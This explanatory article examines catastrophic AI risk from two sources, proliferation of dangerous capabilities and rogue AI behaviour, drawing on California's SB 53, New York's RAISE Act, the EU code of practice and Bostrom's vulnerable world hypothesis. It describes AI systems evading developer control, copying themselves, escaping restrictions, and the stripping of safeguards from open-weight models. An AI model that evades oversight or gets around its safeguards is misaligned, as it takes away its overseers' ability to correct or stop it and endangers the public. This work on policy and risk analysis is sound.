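# Mass-casualty and systemic risks from the spread of powerful AI and from rogue AI behaviour

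## What makes an AI risk catastrophic

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, far more harm than ordinary accidents do. Two dangers recur in laws and expert reports. One is proliferation, in which powerful AI spreads to more and more people and a few of them use it to kill on a large scale or to wreck systems that everybody depends on. The other is rogue AI behaviour, in which an AI system takes consequential action that the people responsible for it did not authorise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the "red lines" several international initiatives have proposed for AI cover both dangers, including help with producing weapons and a system's unauthorised copying of itself.

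Misuse and rogue behaviour differ in whose purpose the harm serves. A model used by a terrorist may be doing exactly what its user asks, whereas a rogue system may cause harm that nobody wanted.

### The technology in brief

The AI at issue is general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes it as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. Developers run a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve, rather than writing its rules by hand. The weights then determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run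 the model.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, defines them as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later rounds of adjustment. The European Union's AI Act instead considers whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These tests can give different results, since a developer whose training method needs less computing power could build a very capable model that stays under California's threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

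Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, where they can monitor how customers use a model and cut off those who abuse it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point to substantial benefits for research and for users with few resources, but also note that nobody can recall the model afterwards, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting its access to the internet. An AI agent is a system that takes many steps and uses tools to reach a goal with little human input. Agents matter to both dangers because they act, and a mistake or an attack may do damage before a person has time to step in.

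### From a worry to a threat model

The claim that AI could kill a great many people is hard to confirm or refute as it stands. A threat model makes the claim easier to examine by setting out a chain from a source of danger, through the conditions it needs, to a specific harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the same exercise as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, and calls it "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

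For biological misuse, the chain might begin when somebody who wants to start an epidemic gets hold of a capable model. The model gives help that this person could not have found elsewhere. The person then manages the physical work, and the disease spreads faster than health services can contain it. A chain for rogue behaviour begins with a system that tends towards something its developers did not intend. The system must also have the ability and access to act on that tendency, its overseers must fail to notice or stop it, and its actions must be able to affect something that lives depend on.

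Setting out the links separately shows which of them a piece of evidence bears on. A model's high score on a biology exam bears on whether it can help, but hardly at all on whether an amateur can do the laboratory work. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so five links at 50% each give about 3%. That is a reason for caution about any single scenario, but many different chains can lead to the same harm, so a low probability for one doesn't show that the total is low.

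### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

National security analysts often split risk into three factors. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, applies the scheme to AI in *Converging Risks* (2026):

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that open a path to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in technology, institutions or the population that let a threat through. Consequence means the harm that follows, including how it spreads and how people respond. Because the factors multiply, a large cut in any one of them reduces the risk, even if the other two stay the same. FAS gives the example of polio vaccination, which made populations less susceptible and left the virus fewer people to spread through, so the risk fell steeply even though the virus still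 existed. During the Cold War, hotlines between governments reduced a vulnerability by making it less likely that one side would misread the other, without removing any warheads.

FAS warn against taking the formula as a literal equation. It works with averages only if the factors are independent, and intelligent attackers make them dependent. Suppose that one hospital's computers would fail in nine attacks out of ten and another's in one out of ten. Their average vulnerability is one half, but an attacker who can tell the two apart will choose the weaker one, so the relevant vulnerability is nine in ten. Defences also change which targets attackers choose, and the consequences of one attack can encourage the next.

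FAS argue that AI can worsen all three factors at once by giving malicious people abilities they lacked, adding opaque components to already complicated systems, and shortening the time available for a response. Rogue behaviour makes the factors harder to separate, because poor supervision of an AI system is a vulnerability that a human attacker might exploit, and it also helps to produce the threat if the system starts to act against its developers' wishes. How seriously people take this possibility depends a good deal on what they think AI is. Those who see it as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, treat humans as the threat actors, while those who expect what FAS call "autonomous power" allow that the system itself may become one. Someone who holds the first view can doubt nearly all claims about rogue AI and still find proliferation alarming.

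Some vulnerabilities are shared across a whole society, such as a population's lack of immunity to a new virus or a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run. The 2017 malware NotPetya spread automatically between connected systems and did damage far beyond its original target. People sometimes call this kind of weakness a "lethal collective vulnerability", which is a description rather than an established technical term. Bengio and colleagues' glossary of more than a hundred terms does not include it. The closest official language is in the EU code, which lists features that make a risk worse: it materialises faster than people can respond, it sets off chain reactions, it is hard or impossible to reverse, or a small number of actors can trigger disproportionate harm.

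### Where public documents draw the line

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin called it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

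The incident must also have one of three causes. The first is that the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The third is that it evades the control of its developer or user.

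Serious injuries count towards this definition's threshold, so an incident with 51 people badly hurt and nobody dead would qualify. Harm from thousands of separate small frauds would not, because no single incident reaches the threshold. Nor would a collapse in share prices, which the act excludes from property damage. Getting a model's expert help with a nerve agent clearly falls under the first of the three causes, but, oddly, a person who uses a model for a cyberattack on a power grid and directs it closely throughout does not clearly fall under any of them, because the second requires the absence of human oversight.

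The act also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. This resembles what specialists call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues count existing AI models among those tools, but the California act does not. In the wording on AGORA, the alternative source must be something "other than a foundation model". The act uses "foundation model" to mean a broadly trained general-purpose model. A company therefore cannot excuse dangerous outputs by showing that a competitor's model produces them too, even when several firms release similar models in quick succession and each adds little risk beyond the last.

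New York has adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds, causes and exclusions almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster also finds the two definitions to be the same in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

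The EU's voluntary code for AI developers, published on July 10, 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It focuses on "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk from the most advanced models that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Companies that sign the code write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable and must justify them. However, every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

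Philosophers of global risk set a far higher threshold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an essay on how a new technology could expose a civilisation to ruin, Nick Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

| Document | People harmed | Economic damage | Status, December 2026 |
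|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage in one incident | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | As in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Voluntary, published July 10, 2025 |
| Bostrom (2019) | 15% of world population, about 1.2 billion people today | World output down by more than half for over a decade | Scholarly definition |

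The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of more than 20 million in lives. Two real events illustrate that range. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). If a frontier model had given expert-level help, the attack would have passed California's threshold on injuries alone. COVID-19 killed millions and caused a global recession, but fell far short of Bostrom's threshold. So two people who disagree about whether AI poses a "catastrophic risk" may agree on every fact but have different rows of the table in mind. Evidence that AI could contribute to another attack like the one in Tokyo is much easier to find than evidence that it could end a civilisation, and does not establish that larger risk.

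Loss of control also has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, note that SB 53, the EU code and a bill in the US Senate all address it. In the EU code, it means that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. SB 53 uses two phrases and defines neither. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, while its list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report, includes "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escapes its restrictions for an hour before engineers stop it has plausibly evaded control under SB 53, but it would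 not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

### How experts classify the two dangers

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional. An "AI race", in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, is structural. Organisational risks are accidental, and "rogue AIs" are a danger internal to the technology. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside everyday failures such as fabricated information and faulty code.

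Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" differently from EU officials, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs and weakened independent judgement. A third, plainer sense is harm that spreads through systems many people depend on, such as power, payments, health care or software. This is the sense that fits NotPetya, and "systemic harm" is a clearer name for it.

Both classifications separate the proliferation of dangerous abilities from rogue behaviour, but in both the categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues class the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, although the people harmed by such an agent face much the same problem as if it had escaped by itself. They class the theft or accidental leak of a model as an organisational risk, although its most worrying result is that the model reaches someone with malicious intent. The categories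 are based on how a chain of events begins, and a chain that begins in one category can easily lead into another.

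## How a technology can make a whole society vulnerable

A population without immunity to a new virus has a weakness that somebody could exploit today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks whether future inventions could create equally serious weaknesses that nobody yet suspects. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those that do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and a drawn ball cannot be put back because a technology cannot be un-invented.

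Bostrom's main thought experiment supposes that a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If the simple method had worked, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept it secret for long. Other physicists would have discovered it too, and he could not have warned them without revealing it. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government ever has, in good part because the materials happen to be so hard to produce.

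### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a conditional claim. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition describes the present world and has three features:

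- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
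- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's death-toll threshold for devastation is 15% of humanity, which he says is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. His economic threshold is a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade, whereas the fall in the Great Depression was 15% or less. He deliberately set the bar below extinction because he was asking whether staying in the default condition could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Even people who deeply distrust government surveillance might accept more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

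Someone who accepts the hypothesis need not expect doom, since civilisation might leave the default condition in time.

### Four types of vulnerability

A type 1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A nuclear bomb that could be made with glass and a battery would be an example.

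In type 2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first would survive fairly unscathed, or might believe it would, and mutual fear could push two ordinary governments into all-out war.

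In Type 2b, "worse global warming", a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up even if no single actor is powerful. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the same emissions might have put the world on course for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C.

These types involve very different motives. Very few people want to blow up a city when doing so would also do them great harm, so type 1 depends on so many people having the means that some of them are bound to have that wish. Types 2a and 2b arise from ordinary motives such as security, money and convenience.

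Type 0, "surprising strangelets", is an accident that requires neither ill will nor bad incentives. A physics experiment would set off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Manhattan Project scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Later, in 1954, the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing.

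For type 0, Bostrom also requires that the people involved would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they misjudged the danger. If the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first, he would class any resulting disaster as type 2a. It would still have been an accident, but rivalry would have driven the decision.

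### Why ease and destructiveness trade off

Bostrom tests the boundary of type 1 with three imaginary weapons. One is "very easy nukes", portable hydrogen bombs that anybody could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This clearly qualifies as type 1. No single bomber could bring down civilisation, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city, without needing to know of one another.

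Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a scenario called "moderately easy nukes", in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. This might not quite meet the paper's threshold for a vulnerability, which is that the technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely. Well-resourced terrorists would become a much greater threat, but the great majority of cities could well escape destruction.

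In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. This scenario does qualify, because only one group has to succeed. Bostrom expects that one would within a few years, given that organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought weapons of this kind.

The last two weapons are equally hard to make, so they differ only in the damage each successful attack does. If deaths add up across attacks, an attack that kills 100,000 people would have to succeed 12,000 times to reach Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion, while one that kills two billion would have to succeed only once. A weapon that is quite hard to use can therefore still create a type 1 vulnerability if one use is enough to reach the threshold.

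### The arithmetic of many actors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one million people could carry out a certain attack if they tried, that one in a million of them is motivated to try in any given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 0.1 expected successful attacks a year

That is an average of one successful attack a decade, though some decades would see two or three and others none. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63%.

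*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the survival of whole civilisations in this way. E is the number of entities that control a means of ending their civilisation, and P is the yearly probability that each will use it. When P is small, the average wait for the first use is about 1/(E × P) years. In the example above, E × P is 0.1, so the average wait is about ten years.

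If the capability then spreads to ten million people and nothing else changes, including how malicious or skilled people are, the expected number of attacks rises to one a year. The chance of at least one attack within a decade exceeds 99.9%.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He gives no data for this figure, and the assumptions around it matter at least as much as the figure itself.

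Independence is the most fragile of these assumptions. A success rate of one in ten could mean that each attempt has its own 10% chance of success, or that the method has a 10% chance of working for everybody and a 90% chance of working for nobody, perhaps because of an obstacle no attacker has noticed yet. The expected number of successful attacks is the same in both cases, but the chance of at least one in a decade is 63% in the first and 10% in the second. Spreading the technology to ten times as many people would barely raise that 10%.

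Motives may not stay constant either. The people who gain a capability late may differ from those who had it first. Bostrom notes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than take part in malicious hacking, but he expects that a first attack would give many more people the idea. Defenders also learn, which may make attempts less likely to succeed each year, although attackers can learn too.

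| Assumption (all figures invented) | Chance of an attack in ten years, one million capable people | The same, ten million capable people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, constant motive and success rate | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Method works for everybody (10% chance) or nobody (90%) | 10% | 10% |
| Newcomers are a tenth as likely to be motivated | 63% | 85% |
| Defenders halve the success rate every year | 18% | 86% |

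In three of the four rows, the spread of the technology makes an attack much more likely. The risk in the second row depends on whether the method works at all, which can't be determined by counting the people capable of trying it.

Similar arithmetic applies to people who mean well. Suppose twenty laboratories each have to decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%. Bostrom and two co-authors had earlier named this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

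### Where the two AI dangers fit

The spread of dangerous AI capabilities fits type 1 well. A capable model might increase the number of people who can attempt an attack, the share of attempts that succeed, or both. These effects multiply, so a model that tripled the number of people and doubled the success rate would raise the expected number of successful attacks sixfold. How far capabilities have spread has to be measured. The trade-off between ease and destructiveness suggests looking hardest at the most destructive attacks. A little help with starting a pandemic could matter more than a lot of help with a weapon that kills dozens, because one successful attempt is enough to cause a pandemic.

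Rogue AI fits Bostrom's typology poorly. His default condition includes a "recognizably human distribution of motives", and the apocalyptic residual consists of people who use a technology. A rogue system would itself be an actor, with tendencies that need not resemble any human motive, so the number of malicious people in the world is a poor guide to how likely the system is to cause harm.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes how a society could become vulnerable without anyone intending harm. Its "state of vulnerability" begins once a sufficiently capable future AI system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause loss of control. From then on, catastrophe requires only a catalyst, which could be a malfunction or misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people intend. The playbook compares this state to a powder keg. In Bostrom's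 terms, it is closest to type 0, which he describes as the limiting case of type 1 in which there are no ill-intentioned actors.

Type 0, however, covers only people who misjudged the risk. Other developers may know that a system could be dangerous and build it anyway because a rival would otherwise build it first. They would be in the position of Manhattan Project scientists facing a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, a parallel Bostrom draws in a note on the race to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. This resembles type 2a, except that the developer risks devastation to win the race rather than causing it deliberately.

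Such a race isn't inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that each weigh the prospect of winning against the potential harm from a superintelligence that does not share human aims. The model has four possible "worlds". In one, the potential harm is great enough for both states that both find it rational to pause. In another, a race is the only stable outcome. In the third, the main obstacle is coordination, and in the fourth, the leader and the follower are in different positions. The type 2a diagnosis therefore depends partly on how dangerous governments believe the technology to be, and evidence could change that belief.

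The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls rogue superintelligence the most discussed instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, but argues that the basic danger is the power such machines confer, whoever or whatever wields it. He would therefore object to dwelling on the difference between human misuse and rogue systems. A focus on rogue systems may lead people who find a machine takeover implausible to dismiss the entire subject. He is right that a rogue AI could confirm Bostrom's hypothesis without fitting neatly into any of the four types. But the types still matter for choosing a remedy, because screening people for murderous intent does not prevent a system from malfunctioning.

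### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe.

The first is to restrict technological development. He rejects a general halt as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe, but favours holding back particularly dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can delay the danger, but does not help much where a defence is far harder to develop than the weapon.

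The second option is to change people's motives, which does little against type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. The number might be one or many thousands, and halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between the new total and the old one. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving covers about a third of a step, so if the plausible range spans three to six steps, it makes a difference in roughly 5 to 10% of cases. Changing motives is more promising against type 2a, where shifting the attitudes of two or three governments could be enough.

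The remaining options are extremely effective preventive policing, aimed mainly at type 1, and strong global governance, aimed mainly at type 2a. Some vulnerabilities require both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

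False alarms would be a severe problem. Suppose, again with an invented error rate, that the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Among eight billion people, it would flag eight million innocent people, against some 8,000 real plotters if Bostrom's figure of one in a million is about right. He speculates that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in ten thousand.

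Bostrom himself also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid, and that a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. But he argues that waiting for proof may not work, because the panopticon would take years to build and the warning before an attack might last only days or hours. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it largely unused, though he concedes that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism" for anyone who later seized control of it.

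Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends worldwide surveillance. One reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics treat his analysis as advocacy. The essayist replied by pointing to the abstract of Bostrom's paper, which states that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Both have a point. Bostrom asserts that need, but he presents it as one consideration in favour of surveillance, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict.

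In the same debate, the essayist argued that good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without a panopticon. The reader replied that if they could, the pathogen would not be a black ball, because a black ball by definition devastates civilisation by default. This is logically correct, but it makes the hypothesis less useful for guiding policy. Nobody facing a new pathogen can know in advance whether it is a black ball, and the answer may depend on how much society has already spent on defence. Another commenter added that a defence must be put in place as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere.

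The essayist's remaining objection is that an AI system with access to most of what people see and hear, and the power to call out armed officers, would be a disaster in the making. Bostrom's panopticon keeps human officers in charge of the response, but a society that built it to contain the spread of dangerous capabilities would still be giving a rogue AI much of the access it needs.

### Is the hypothesis true?

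Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted a related claim, then popular in the technology world, that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for one. Sandberg said that weapons had grown vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that lethality per dollar was about the same for an AK-47 as for a nuclear weapon, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

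This is good evidence against a steady rise in what small groups can do, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad invention at some point. Such an invention need not be predictable from earlier data. Nielsen's favourite example is Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Hanson's other objection is that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme and unlikely scenarios can support stronger government, but equally extreme ones can support weaker government, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He faults Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the second kind, which Bostrom justifies by saying that people already know the downsides of strong government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson mentions some of his own fears, including that a world government might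 rot or commit "civilizational suicide". This objection is strong because a fair comparison needs probabilities for both permanent tyranny and a black ball, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

Nielsen takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis more seriously than Hanson does, but doubts that we should be asking whether it is true or false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to arise, even under present institutions. He sees a continuum between the two. Neither can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies, and even a catastrophe would not show that it had been nearly inevitable.

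Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that no technology is a black ball in isolation. A pathogen's deadliness depends on the immune systems it meets, and a fire's destructiveness depends on building materials, fire brigades and laws. He therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900, he writes, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at the cost of a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. Hanson would want a data series to support that judgement.

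Nielsen's question emphasises defence more than Bostrom's urn does. Matches are still dangerous, but societies have made the surroundings in which people use them safer, with fire codes, better materials and alarms. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

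## Proliferation: how dangerous capabilities spread

The time a society has to build defences against a dangerous capability depends partly on how quickly that capability spreads beyond the people who first had it. "Proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where it means the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The comparison with AI is loose, because every bomb needs its own scarce material, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing.

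### Five routes

A developer can sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, or it can publish the weights. Foreign intelligence services or disloyal employees can steal weights that the developer meant to keep private. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a practice known as distillation. If training becomes cheap enough, more organisations can build an equivalent model themselves.

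| Route | Who gains the capability | Safeguards that survive | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Customers, and anyone who gets hold of an account | All of them, though some users find ways round | Yes, by blocking users or withdrawing the model |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who owns or rents suitable computers | Those inside the model, until somebody removes them | No |
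| Theft of weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares with | As for open release | Only by recovering every copy |
| Distillation | The rival, and whoever it sells or gives its model to | Only what the rival adds | No, though the original developer can cut off further access |
| Falling training cost | Every organisation that can now afford the training | Only what the new developer adds | No |

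Anthropic restricts access to its Claude Mythos models, which are among the best at hacking, so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On December 8 Anthropic announced that it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Neither step would have been possible with a model whose weights were already public.

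Most of the safeguards inside an open-weight model are shallow. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on biosecurity policy, says that refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of variants with every safeguard deliberately removed are already in circulation. They had earlier noted that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. Licence terms are little help either. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the three researchers cite allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use, which the licence forbade.

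Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment on fairly small models, with 6.9 billion weights, in which researchers filtered out text related to biological risk before training. The models then scored close to chance on questions about the subject. They still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question.

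Theft would initially give far fewer people access to a model than publication does, and a thief who wants an advantage has a reason not to share it. But a stolen model could be the best in existence rather than one some months behind, and the victim might not notice the theft, in which case defenders would get no warning.

How much a rival can learn through distillation depends on what the original model will output. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 samples, while the most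 capable models averaged 20 out of 41. The technology news site The Decoder suggested distillation as an explanation. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is a guess about how Moonshot trained its model, but it fits the test results. If it is right, safeguards on a closed model also limit what imitators can copy.

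Training a model to a given level of capability takes much less computation than it did in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its estimates, the original March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scored 146. Kimi K2.5, released the following month, scored 148 with about a seventeenth of the computation at which California's law starts to count a model as frontier. Some of this reduction may come from distillation, so the two routes to proliferation are hard to separate in practice.

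### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers have measured open-weight release far better than the other routes, because anyone can test the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, pairs each leading open-weight model with the closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases.

The main comparison used 70 short tasks. The easiest would suit a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also ran both models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got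 about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months its internal tests had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

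Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, across all subjects, the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. That gap amounted to 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly, from around three months in October 2025, and over the same period the cyber gap measured by AISI was narrowing. Epoch's measure of cyber ability showed a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

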